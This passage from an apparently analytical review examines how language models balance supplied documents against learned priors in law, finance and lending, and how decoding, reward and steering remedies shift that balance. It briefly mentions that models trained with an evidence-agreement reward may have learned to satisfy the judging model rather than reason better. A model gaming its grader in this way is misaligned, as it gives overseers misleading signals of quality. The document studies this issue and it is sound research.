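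*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes the models' failures on *LawShift* as a return to outdated concepts from the training data. *LawShift* itself suggests that the models may have been matching keywords, because all of them did worse when a revision used indirect wording than when it was explicit. If so, models that review contracts probably have the same weakness and might mistake a clause that shifts liability in unfamiliar words for a standard one, though *LawShift* did not test contracts.

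Invented statutes help separate these causes because a model has no memory of them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, wrote short statutes that defined nonsense words and asked GPT-3 whether a given subsection applied to a person. It answered 78% correctly on the simplest ones. In nearly all of its errors, it said that a subsection applied when it did not. With two worked examples, it scored 100% on the simplest statutes but only 81% on the largest. GPT-3 therefore made many mistakes even without a familiar rule to mislead it. It is far weaker than today's models, but the control is still useful. If a model fails on an amended statute and succeeds on an equally complex invented one, its memory of the old rule is the likely cause.

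### The right section with the wrong text

A model given the statute doesn't have to recall it, but this only helps if the text is the right version. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured the effect of using the wrong version in Thailand. In one case the Supreme Court decided in 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not include siblings. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads the current text awards the sister the money.

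Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct section numbers, with either the current text or the text in force on the day of the decision. They scored answers out of 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Where a section had been amended, models given the current text scored 0.25 points lower on average than those given the older text. The loss was 0.45 where the rule had changed and zero where only the wording had. Where the section had been repealed, leaving the model nothing to cite, the loss was 0.79. These losses look small next to the TALD-Bench gap, partly because the bar scale gives credit for reasoning even when the result is wrong. The paper states that no earlier legal benchmark grades models on the version of the law, but TALD-Bench, which it lists, does.

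The problem could affect a lot of legal research. Of 156,650 Thai decisions, 51% cite law that has since changed, and for the Supreme Court it is 67%. A model that summarizes an old decision alongside current statutes will often mix two versions of the law. These figures don't measure how often a new case falls under old law, which is probably much less common.

Such mistakes are harder to catch than invented citations, for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. Looking up an invented citation exposes the error because the case or provision doesn't exist. In the sister's case, the section exists and is the one the court cited, and the model may quote its current text perfectly, so comparing its citations with the court's would reveal no error. In the guarantee case, checking only whether the article of the Code is real would also miss the mistake. To catch either mistake, someone has to compare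 the dates of the events with the dates when the text was in force.

### Deference to misleading legal texts

A model can also trust a legal text too much when the text is wrong, which is a form of context-memory conflict. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the real acts, and then with versions in which an AI model had changed details such as dates, scope or the relation between two acts. The changes were meant to lead the reader to a wrong option without stating it. The prompt allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading. For comparison, the researchers did the same with medical exam questions and supporting passages.

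| Model | EU law: memory | EU law: real text | EU law: altered text | Medicine: memory | Medicine: supporting text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 87% | 90% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% | 81% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 67% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 63% | 64% | 12% |

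Real legal texts helped a great deal, but with altered texts, four of the five models in the table scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Altering only a fifth of the legal text lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88% to 36%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer especially readily to the texts they are given in law, where they lack firm knowledge of their own. Their figures support this only for the two GPT-OSS models, which kept over half of their medical answers right. The other models' accuracy fell sharply in medicine too, and Llama-3.1 did worse there than in law. They also argue that larger models defer more, but GPT-OSS 120B and 20B were almost equally easy to mislead. Llama-3.1 resisted altered legal texts best, but it also benefited least from real ones, so it may have used the texts less.

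It is also unclear how much of this deference is a mistake. A lawyer who received what appeared to be an official regulation with the wrong effective date would probably rely on it too, at least until checking the official source, though no lawyers took the test. The models answered only 50% to 70% of the questions correctly on their own, so relying on the text would usually be right if most texts were authentic. Checking that a document is authentic and in force before giving it to a model seems a better remedy than training models to rely less on legislation.

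### Models and judges on unusual facts

Even when the right law is settled, a model may give the usual outcome instead of applying that law to the facts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to assess recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model read the facts and the relevant national law, then decided whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's on 22 cases.

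GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court in 77% to 82% of the cases, depending on the prompt. The Court had found a violation in 77% of all the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. Raina and colleagues list a bias towards finding violations among the model's recurring faults. The sample contains only about five cases in which the state won, which is too few to measure that bias.

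In one of those cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to an inmate. The Court accepted the restriction because staff can't reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, and published books pose less of a risk. GPT-5.4 missed this difference. It was also vague about whether the restriction had a legal basis, partly because it had not seen the parties' submissions, in which nobody disputed the point. Its overall reasoning covered the steps of the Court's test, and the students rated it 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for completeness. A detailed instruction on how to reason raised that rating but did not make the decisions more accurate.

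*JusticeAxis* (2026) offers a more precise way to measure how a model's decisions depart from a court's. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments: the court's, one that applies the statute rigidly regardless of the circumstances, and one that relies on unsupported legal grounds. The method then places a model's decision according to which of the three it most resembles. A model that follows the usual rule and overlooks an unusual circumstance should be closest to the rigid judgment, while one that gives the circumstance too much weight should be closest to the unsupported one.

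Such comparisons need human graders for now. Raina and colleagues found that three AI judges agreed with one another more than with the students. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement disputes. The models did well on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. AI graders often disagreed with the official examiners about those written judgments.

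## Do financial models weigh the evidence or recall the company?

A language model's training text includes years of news about every large company. This may bias the model in favor of a company even after a bad report. If the question concerns a date before training ended, the model may also have learned what the share price did next. Neither should replace the information in the prompt. But a company's name is useful evidence, because the same announcement can be good news from one company and bad news from another.

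### Invented arguments about real companies

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and for selling each share. Every buy argument predicted a 5% rise and every sell argument a 5% fall. Each tested model read a balanced set in random order and had to choose "buy" or "sell", with no option to wait. It did this ten times per company, and the researchers calculated a score:

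preference = (buy decisions − sell decisions) ÷ (buy decisions + sell decisions)

Eight buys and two sells give 0.6. A model that always sells scores −1, and one that always buys scores 1.

| Model | Technology | Everyday goods | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
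| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

All six models preferred technology companies to makers of everyday goods, and the largest companies to the smallest. Lee and colleagues suggest that models form stronger priors about companies that appear more often in training text. The arguments may also affect the ranking of sectors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote them, may make a more convincing case for buying a software company than a soap maker. But they can't explain the differences between models, because all six received arguments from the same set.

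A preference for buying isn't an error in itself. The evidence here is balanced, as with the evenly matched passages in Xie and colleagues' tests, so a model should rely on its prior. Companies that stay in the index for five years have mostly done well. The score also doesn't measure how strong the prior is. A model that always chose the likelier outcome would score 1 whether it put the chance of a rise at 51% or 99%.

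In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) repeated the balanced test on five open models. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.62, well below its score in the earlier test, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.58. Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small scored close to zero, and DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, scored 0.10. A preference can also affect which evidence a model collects. When the researchers adjusted Qwen3-8B towards neutrality and had it research companies' earnings calls, the share of its searches that looked for bad news rose by 88%.

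### When the arguments favor the other side

Lee and colleagues then took the companies that each model favored most and tilted the arguments against its preference, for instance by giving three reasons to sell and two to buy. They measured how often the model gave way:

flip rate = decisions that went against the model's preference ÷ all decisions

When the prompt contained only opposing arguments, every model reversed its position almost every time. Models reversed far less often when the prompt also contained any argument for the side they favored, even though the opposing arguments always outnumbered the supporting ones. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, were especially unlikely to reverse.

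The researchers call this confirmation bias, but a strong prior can produce the same pattern under Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the share will rise, and each argument doubles the odds in favor of its side. Three sell arguments alone lower the odds to 3 to 8, so the model should sell. If the prompt adds two buy arguments, the odds are 3 to 2, and the model should buy. Bias would be clearer if the model switched to selling after one sell argument but not after three sell arguments and two buy arguments, because the net evidence is the same in both cases.

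In another test, Lee and colleagues kept the number of arguments equal and made the opposing ones stronger. The arguments came from momentum investors, who buy shares that have been rising, and contrarians, who buy shares that have fallen and expect a recovery. All six models had favored contrarian arguments, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only slightly. The favored side predicted a 5% move, while the other side predicted up to 15%. Even at 15%, most models switched sides less than 60% of the time. If one of the two forecasts must come true, an investor should stay with the 5% side only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. That much confidence in one style of investing is hard to justify, so this test is better evidence that the models' priors overrode the evidence than the test that varied the number of arguments.

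The researchers also compared how uncertain two of the models were, using entropy, which is 0 bits when a model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two options. DeepSeek-V3 was confident when the arguments were balanced and became much less certain when they went against its preference. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty as a kind of cognitive dissonance, but it may just mean that the evidence was having some effect. For example, a model whose confidence in buying falls from 95% to 60% still buys, but its entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits.

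Lee and colleagues caution that their design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which can detect that one side has more or stronger arguments and so avoid the intended conflict. A model that does this should count as passing, since a good analyst would do the same. The results therefore may not apply to the reasoning models that firms now use.

Some preferences come from outdated or missing information. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, asked a Gemma model to pick airline shares. Its choices changed when they suppressed what it had learned from 2014 to 2016 reports on two airlines whose fortunes had since reversed. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, describe a study in which ChatGPT was more optimistic and less accurate about Chinese companies than the Chinese model DeepSeek. The difference disappeared when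 the researchers put Chinese news in the prompt, so in this case new evidence corrected ChatGPT's prior.

### Remembering what happened next

Analysts often backtest a trading strategy by applying it to past prices to see what it would have earned. This is risky with a language model because, if its training data include reports of how a share performed in 2021, it can "forecast" 2021 from memory. This false forecasting skill is called look-ahead bias. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing prices to within 1% for dates inside its training period but made far larger errors for later dates.

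Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They tested the systems over two six-month periods with similar market gains, about 14% in 2021 and 13% in 2024. The systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. They also altered the inputs for ten well-known companies, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same.

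Those percentages don't measure how often prior override occurred, because some of the alterations may not have changed the right decision. The fall in returns may also have other causes. People who design trading systems tend to adjust them until they do well on past data, so later returns would probably fall even if the model remembered nothing. Li and colleagues showed separately that GPT-4o and two other models could answer 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events, but this doesn't establish that the models use that knowledge when they make forecasts.

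### The recall test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper they revised in June 2026, proposed a way to test whether memory affects forecasts. They give a model only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read the probability it assigns to each word before it picks one, then add two of them:

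recall score = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means the model predicts a direction, and a score near 0 means it answers "unknown". Since the prompt contains no news, any prediction must come from training.

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Gao and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how Kodak's shares moved on July 29, without including any headline in the prompt. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, and "down" and "unknown" less than 0.00001 each, so the recall score was about 0.9999.

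This shows that the model has memorized the event, but not that it would use the memory to judge the news. The headline in the researchers' example, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", already reported a huge rise, so a model with no memory of the event would also classify it as good news.

To find out whether memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues used 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. Llama rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and they compared this signal with the next day's return. If the model only interprets the headline, its rating should be about as useful on days it remembers as on days it doesn't. If memory affects the rating, the rating should predict returns better on the days it remembers. They estimated this with a regression:

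next-day return = b × signal + d × (signal × recall score) + other terms

The other terms are the recall score itself and adjustments for each company and date. A positive d is the sign of look-ahead bias.

With the recall score left out, each one-step increase in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With the score included, the increase was 0.141 points when the model recalled nothing about the day and 0.303 points when it was certain. Raising the recall score by one standard deviation added 0.067 points to the return associated with each step, or 32% of the original 0.21. But on days with no recall, the signal still had about two thirds of its average strength, so memory doesn't account for most of the apparent skill.

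The researchers also checked whether the model's memories were accurate enough to matter. The difference between the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down" could by itself predict returns when the recall score was in the top half, but had no detectable relation to returns when the score was in the bottom half. In a second application, Llama read earnings calls and predicted how much companies would invest two quarters later. Raising the recall score by one standard deviation strengthened the signal by only 12%, and the model seldom remembered companies' quarterly investment, which gets much less press coverage than their share prices.

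### How much of the skill is memory?

Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and its recall score falls almost to zero for questions about dates immediately after that. None of the 7,806 questions about share prices in 2024 scored above 0.0001, whereas the average for 2020 was about 0.88. This is strong evidence that the score measures what the model learned in training.

The d term was no longer statistically significant in 2024. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that memory had strengthened the earlier forecasts, but it is weak support because every recall score was near zero, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate d. The earlier result could also have arisen because the model remembers dramatic days best, and headlines may predict returns better on those days even for a reader with no memory of them. The 2024 data can't rule this out. Comparing equally newsworthy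 days from before and after the cutoff would be more informative.

The headline signal persisted in 2024, when each step was worth 0.44 points, more than in the earlier years. Roy and colleagues also cite a study that compared models trained only on text up to a given date with a much larger conventional model. Both kinds of model earned similar returns for the risk they took, and the study concluded that look-ahead bias was modest when forecasting next-day returns from news. Li and colleagues found a larger drop, perhaps because their systems traded shares in prominent companies whose price histories GPT-4o knew well.

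Other ways of detecting memory have been less successful. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, typically from how well the model predicts it. Roy and colleagues reported in March 2026 that using such scores to filter out forecasts improved a portfolio's risk-adjusted return by 49%. They later withdrew the claim, partly because they had deducted trading costs from the comparison strategies but not from their own. In the corrected analysis, the scores' apparent ability to identify which models had training data covering a given date came mostly from differences in scale between models. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the scores did about as well as guessing.

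Trading in real time avoids look-ahead bias, because no model can have seen the outcome. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported on 11 real-time trading contests between AI models. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Most professional fund managers also do worse than the market, so these results don't show that the models are worse than people. They do suggest that backtests with very high returns deserve suspicion.

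### Hiding the company's name

One common precaution is to hide the company's identity from the model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes replacing every company name and stock symbol with a numbered placeholder before the model sees the prompt. This removes the most direct cue for recalling the outcome and should also reduce the effect of any general bias the model has about the company. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites earlier research in which company names and general knowledge interfered with a model's judgment of whether financial news was positive.

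Masking is only partly effective because the rest of the text can identify the company. For example, a July 2020 story about a photographic film maker that received a government loan to produce drug ingredients is obviously about Kodak. Gao and colleagues report that, in earlier tests by other researchers, models could recall past values despite masking and despite instructions to ignore later events.

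Masking also removes information that a good analyst would use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts. For a struggling retailer this probably means deeper trouble, but for a profitable technology company it may mean better control of costs. If masking leaves only the fact that some company will cut some number of jobs, the model can't tell which explanation applies.

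They measured this loss with transcripts of earnings calls from after the models' training had ended, so that no model could remember the outcome. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. Its estimates were better with the original text than with either of two masked versions. In a regression with both estimates, the masked one added no significant predictive power. Results were similar with a larger model and a reasoning model, and masking also weakened predictions of share returns.

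Wu and colleagues then restored one kind of detail at a time. Restoring numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered much more of the lost accuracy than restoring places did. They also asked the model to quote its evidence on ten credit-risk factors. About 40% of the loss came from cases where masking had removed the supporting passage or led the model to a different one. In the other 60%, the model cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. This suggests that the company's name helps a model interpret the evidence, as variable names did in the scientific datasets discussed earlier.

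A drop in accuracy after masking can mean that the model can no longer recall the outcome, that it understands the text less well, or both. Researchers need results from after the training cutoff to separate these effects. Masking is worthwhile in a backtest, where the model may have memorized the outcome. In live analysis there is no outcome to recall, so masking removes useful context, though it may still help to check whether a recommendation depends on the company's reputation.

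### Lending when conditions change

An ordinary household gets no press coverage, so a model judging its loan application is unlikely to remember the outcome. But the model still has a learned prior about how often borrowers default, which a recession can make outdated. A model that kept the old default rate would underestimate the risk even if it read the application correctly, like a diagnostic model that assumes too low a rate of disease.

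The meaning of the evidence can change too. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, many lenders let customers pause payments without recording them as late. A clean recent record was then weaker evidence that a borrower could pay, so a model that had learned the usual likelihood ratio would have given that record too much weight. New data correct such errors slowly because most defaults happen months after the loan.

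Language models don't automatically predict loan repayment better than older lending models. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a GPT model to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment, then compared its answers with real outcomes from LendingClub, a US online lender. The model's AUC, the probability that it rates a random repaid loan as more likely to be repaid than a random unpaid one, was 50.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Conventional machine-learning models did better. The researchers suspect that language in the training text biased the predictions, but this was only their first, simple prompt, and asking the model to play the borrower may have contributed to the poor result.

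### Language models and loan files

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a narrower task, answering loan officers' questions about mortgage applications. Its 188 test cases used synthetic bank statements and application forms, so the researchers knew every right answer. Models were graded by F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 80.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.7%, GPT-5.5 79.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.1%. The models were much more likely to include transactions that didn't belong than to miss ones that did.

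Some of Gemini's errors came from false general beliefs, such as that all wire transfers are international. Toles and colleagues also gave each model two versions of every question, with different documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had gotten the first wrong as when it had gotten the first right. The researchers conclude that most errors come from stable false beliefs rather than chance. However, some questions may be harder than others, which would also make a model more likely to get both versions wrong.

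The name test gives clearer evidence of a learned association. The researchers added deposits labeled only "ACH CREDIT" and the name of a person or company, then asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. ACH is a US network for bank transfers, so the label gave little reason to suspect a foreign source. The seven models flagged 16% of the deposits with English names as foreign, compared with 74% of those with non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 never flagged an English name. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged every name written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Writing those names in the Latin alphabet lowered the average share flagged across all seven models from 92% to 53%.

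The question asked what "could" be foreign, so flagging a deposit wasn't necessarily wrong. But money from someone with an English name could also come from abroad, and the labels differed only in the name. The models seem to have treated the name as evidence of where the money came from, which could mean extra checks or delays for some applicants.

Models may do better when they check a file against written rules one at a time. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank using Claude Opus 4.8. The model first turned the bank's lending policy into a list of 36 rules. It then checked a company's loan application against each rule and gave a verdict, such as that information was missing or that a person should review the case. A revised policy would need a new list, but the model would not have to rely on lending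 rules it learned in training.

Bank staff must record any departure from the rules as a policy exception. The prototype checked 11 real applications with 13 known exceptions and flagged 11 of the exceptions. For one of the other two, the model recognized the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. For the other, it could not tell whether some conditions listed in the file belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. The prototype also found problems that the bank's reviewers had missed, such as a loan without enough collateral.

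Voboril reports that the prototype tends to flag too much. Its false alarm rate is unknown because an expert reviewed only selected findings. Every application in the test had at least one exception. The prototype checks whether an application follows the policy, not whether the borrower will repay, so loans that meet a policy written for good times could still fail in a recession.

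## Can training make models give new evidence its due weight?

Developers can make a model rely more on its evidence by adjusting the scores it gives possible next words as it answers, by retraining it, or by changing numbers inside it while it runs. These remedies can make a model less likely to ignore a correct document but easier to mislead with a false one. *ClashEval* and *HealthContradict* (2025), which tests models on conflicting health information, measure both how often models ignore correct documents and how often they follow false ones. Many studies of remedies measure only whether the model follows the document, so they can't detect whether it has become easier to mislead.

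### Amplifying the document

Contrastive decoding compares the scores a model gives each possible next word with and without the document in the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combined the two scores like this:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

At a = 0 the model answers as usual, and a larger a gives the document more influence. For example, suppose the remembered answer scores 2.0 with the document and 3.0 without it, while the document's answer scores 1.5 with the document and 0 without it. Normally the model would choose the remembered answer, by 2.0 to 1.5. At a = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for the remembered answer and 2.25 for the document's, so the model chooses the document's answer.

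The method multiplies whatever effect the document already had. In the example, the document cut the remembered answer's lead from 3.0 points to 0.5, a shift of 2.5. Setting a = 0.5 makes the shift 1.5 times as large, or 3.75. In Grether's formula, this amounts to multiplying b, the weight on the evidence, by 1 + a. The same setting would exactly correct a model that gave evidence two thirds of its proper weight, but it would make a model that already weighed evidence correctly overreact. The formula does not account for whether the document is true, so if the remembered answer was right, the same calculation produces an error.

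Shi and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier. One of them, LLaMA, was given text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answered that Argentina had won twice. On questions whose documents contained a swapped-in name, contrastive decoding with a = 1 raised the accuracy of LLaMA's 30-billion-parameter version from 10% to 38%. But they counted the swapped-in name as the correct answer, so a model that always answered with the false name would have scored 100%.

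### Trading one error for the other

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. For each model, they paired correct documents with facts it got wrong however they phrased the question, and false documents with facts it always got right. Then they varied a. At a = −1 the formula uses only the model's memory, and at a = −0.25 the document has three quarters of its usual effect.

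| Model | Correct document, a = −1 | Correct document, a = −0.25 | False document, a = −1 | False document, a = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 71% | 92% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 92% | 82% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 66% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 73% | 74% | 4% |

Every gain in accuracy with correct documents came with a large loss with false ones. Above a = 0, where contrastive decoding operates, accuracy with false documents was close to zero. Contrastive decoding at a = 1 also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy with correct documents from 60% to 22%, partly because the model often kept writing after it had given the answer and the scoring required an exact match.

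Jiang and colleagues' own method checks, at each word, whether the document makes the model more confident in its top word. If so, it amplifies the document's influence, and otherwise it moves the model back towards memory. Accuracy with false documents rose from between 1% and 5% to between 16% and 33%. With correct documents, Llama 3 8B improved by 16 points and three other models lost 2 to 4 points. The method did better than any fixed setting they tried, but the models still failed on at least two thirds of the false documents.

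A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a document is true, as the similar correction tested on *ClashEval* also suggested. *When to Trust Context* (2025) reports that models accepted even badly distorted claims more than 70% of the time on subjects they knew poorly.

A document can also mislead a model without contradicting the correct answer. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes a model that correctly dated the normalisation of US relations with China to January 1, 1979, but answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. The paper's method keeps the model's original answer when the document barely changes the word probabilities and the model is confident without it. Otherwise it mostly uses the document as normal, with contrastive decoding for only 1% to 2% of words. The method offers little protection against persuasive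 falsehoods, because they change the probabilities a lot. On 100 hard questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passages, 29% with them, and 31% with both the passages and the method.

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether the document conflicts with the model's memory and uses contrastive decoding only if it does. This protects ordinary answers, but the system still treats the document as right whenever the two conflict. All these methods also need the model's word scores, and some commercial services supply only the finished text.

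### Rewarding answers that agree with the record

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each training question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave up to 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for a valid format and up to 2 for reasoning that agreed with the evidence. A separate model judged agreement by comparing the reasoning with one section of the patient's record at a time, such as the physical exam or an imaging report. For each section, it took the probability that the text supported the reasoning and subtracted the probability that the text contradicted it. The reward used the result furthest from zero.

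The researchers trained models on 3,700 intensive-care cases and tested them on 1,000 others, asking them to name heart diagnoses. They also trained models on 954 bar exam questions and tested them on 173 others, giving them the legal passage that answered each question.

| Model | Heart: F1 score | Heart: correct and supported | Bar exam: accuracy | Bar exam: correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
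| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 32% → 62% | 43% → 50% | 14% → 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 27% → 55% | 57% → 61% | 19% → 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2 → 46.8 | 35% → 42% | 48% → 49% | 20% → 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 31% → 38% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 38% |

The two Llama models improved greatly at diagnosis, while the Gemma models gained about 3 points. The gains in bar exam accuracy are within the margin of error of about 9 points either way. In every row, the share of answers that were both correct and supported rose more than accuracy did. However, the model that judged support in these results had also given the rewards during training, so the trained models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. When an independent model judged the heart diagnoses, the gains in correct and supported answers fell from 5–30 points to 1–16 points.

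Most of the improvement in diagnosis came from rewarding correct answers. Llama 3.2 3B reached an F1 score of 57.5 when trained with rewards for correct answers and format. Adding the reward for agreement lowered its score to 54.5, and two Gemma models lost 3 and 5 points. The loss may be acceptable in exchange for reasoning that a doctor can check against the record, but the agreement reward did not itself make diagnoses more accurate.

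Tamo and colleagues did not test cases in which one altered detail changes the answer, and their reward could miss such a detail. In the anencephaly case, a model might reason that a drowsy patient on anticoagulants probably has a brain bleed. Suppose the medication list supports this reasoning with a score of 0.9 and the line about anencephaly contradicts it with a score of −0.6. The reward uses only the 0.9, so the model would receive a nearly full reward despite ignoring the decisive fact. Averaging all the scores, or using the most negative one, would lower the reward.

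The reward would also favour agreement with a false document, and Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the source could pass into well-supported answers. They didn't measure how often this happens. Training without such a reward can instead make a model rely more on its memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier findings that this happens when a model is trained on questions it can already answer, and that training on passages that contradict its memory makes it rely more on the input.

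### Training on near-identical images

A model can also learn from pairs of images that look alike but have different answers. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,778 such pairs. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when the researchers substituted the similar image. A model that answers from the wording of the question gives the same answer both times and doesn't receive the half point.

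After training, the model's accuracy on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. Cases in which it was wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. Other results suggest that the model did not rely more on images than before. It gave the same answer to 70% of questions when the researchers scrambled the image, up from 52% before training. Its accuracy without an image rose from 34.5% to 50.8%, a larger gain than with one, so much of what it learned seems to have come from the text.

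The way the researchers paired images may explain part of this. They matched each image with the most similar one whose recorded answer was different, but that answer was to the second image's own question. The first question might well have the same answer for both images, in which case the half point rewarded changing an answer that should have stayed the same. Having a radiologist confirm that the finding differs would fix this but cost more.

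The evidence that the gain carries over to unfamiliar images is weak. Three of the four benchmarks also supplied training pairs. On the fourth, accuracy rose by 6 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a 6-point loss to an 18-point gain. The researchers did not test whether a false written report could mislead the trained model.

### Changing one number inside a model

Park and colleagues corrected a model's leaning towards buying or selling shares by changing one neuron, which is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes. They looked for neurons that strongly affected the scores for "buy" and "sell", then added a fixed amount to one of them at every word the model read or wrote. They chose the amount using some companies and checked it on others. When the arguments for buying and selling were balanced, this moved Qwen3-8B's preference from 0.58 to −0.01 and Llama 4 Scout's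 from 0.62 to −0.03, where 0 means equal numbers of buy and sell decisions.

To find out whether the models still responded to evidence, the researchers varied the mix of four arguments from all negative to all positive. The results closely fitted this curve:

preference = tanh(k × (x − d))

Here x is the balance of positive and negative arguments, d is the balance at which the model buys half the time, and k is how strongly it responds to the arguments. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. On this curve, the logarithm of the odds of buying is 2kx − 2kd, so −2kd acts as the prior and k as the weight on the evidence.

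For Qwen3-8B, the adjustment moved d from −0.35 to 0.02, while k changed only from 1.81 to 1.98. On balanced evidence, its odds of buying fell from about 3.5:1 to nearly even. Llama 4 Scout's k barely changed either, from 2.08 to 1.99. The adjustment therefore corrects a biased prior but doesn't help a model that gives evidence too little weight. A false report would probably mislead the model about as easily as before, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

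The right setting also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B needed −11 to be neutral in the buy-or-sell test and −34 when it searched earnings calls. The adjustment controls only the overall leaning, so a model that is neutral on average can still prefer technology companies to makers of everyday goods. The adjustment was still more reliable than instructions. Mistral Small was already neutral, but it chose to buy every time after it was told its measured leaning and asked to weigh both sides evenly.

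### Teaching a model which sources to trust

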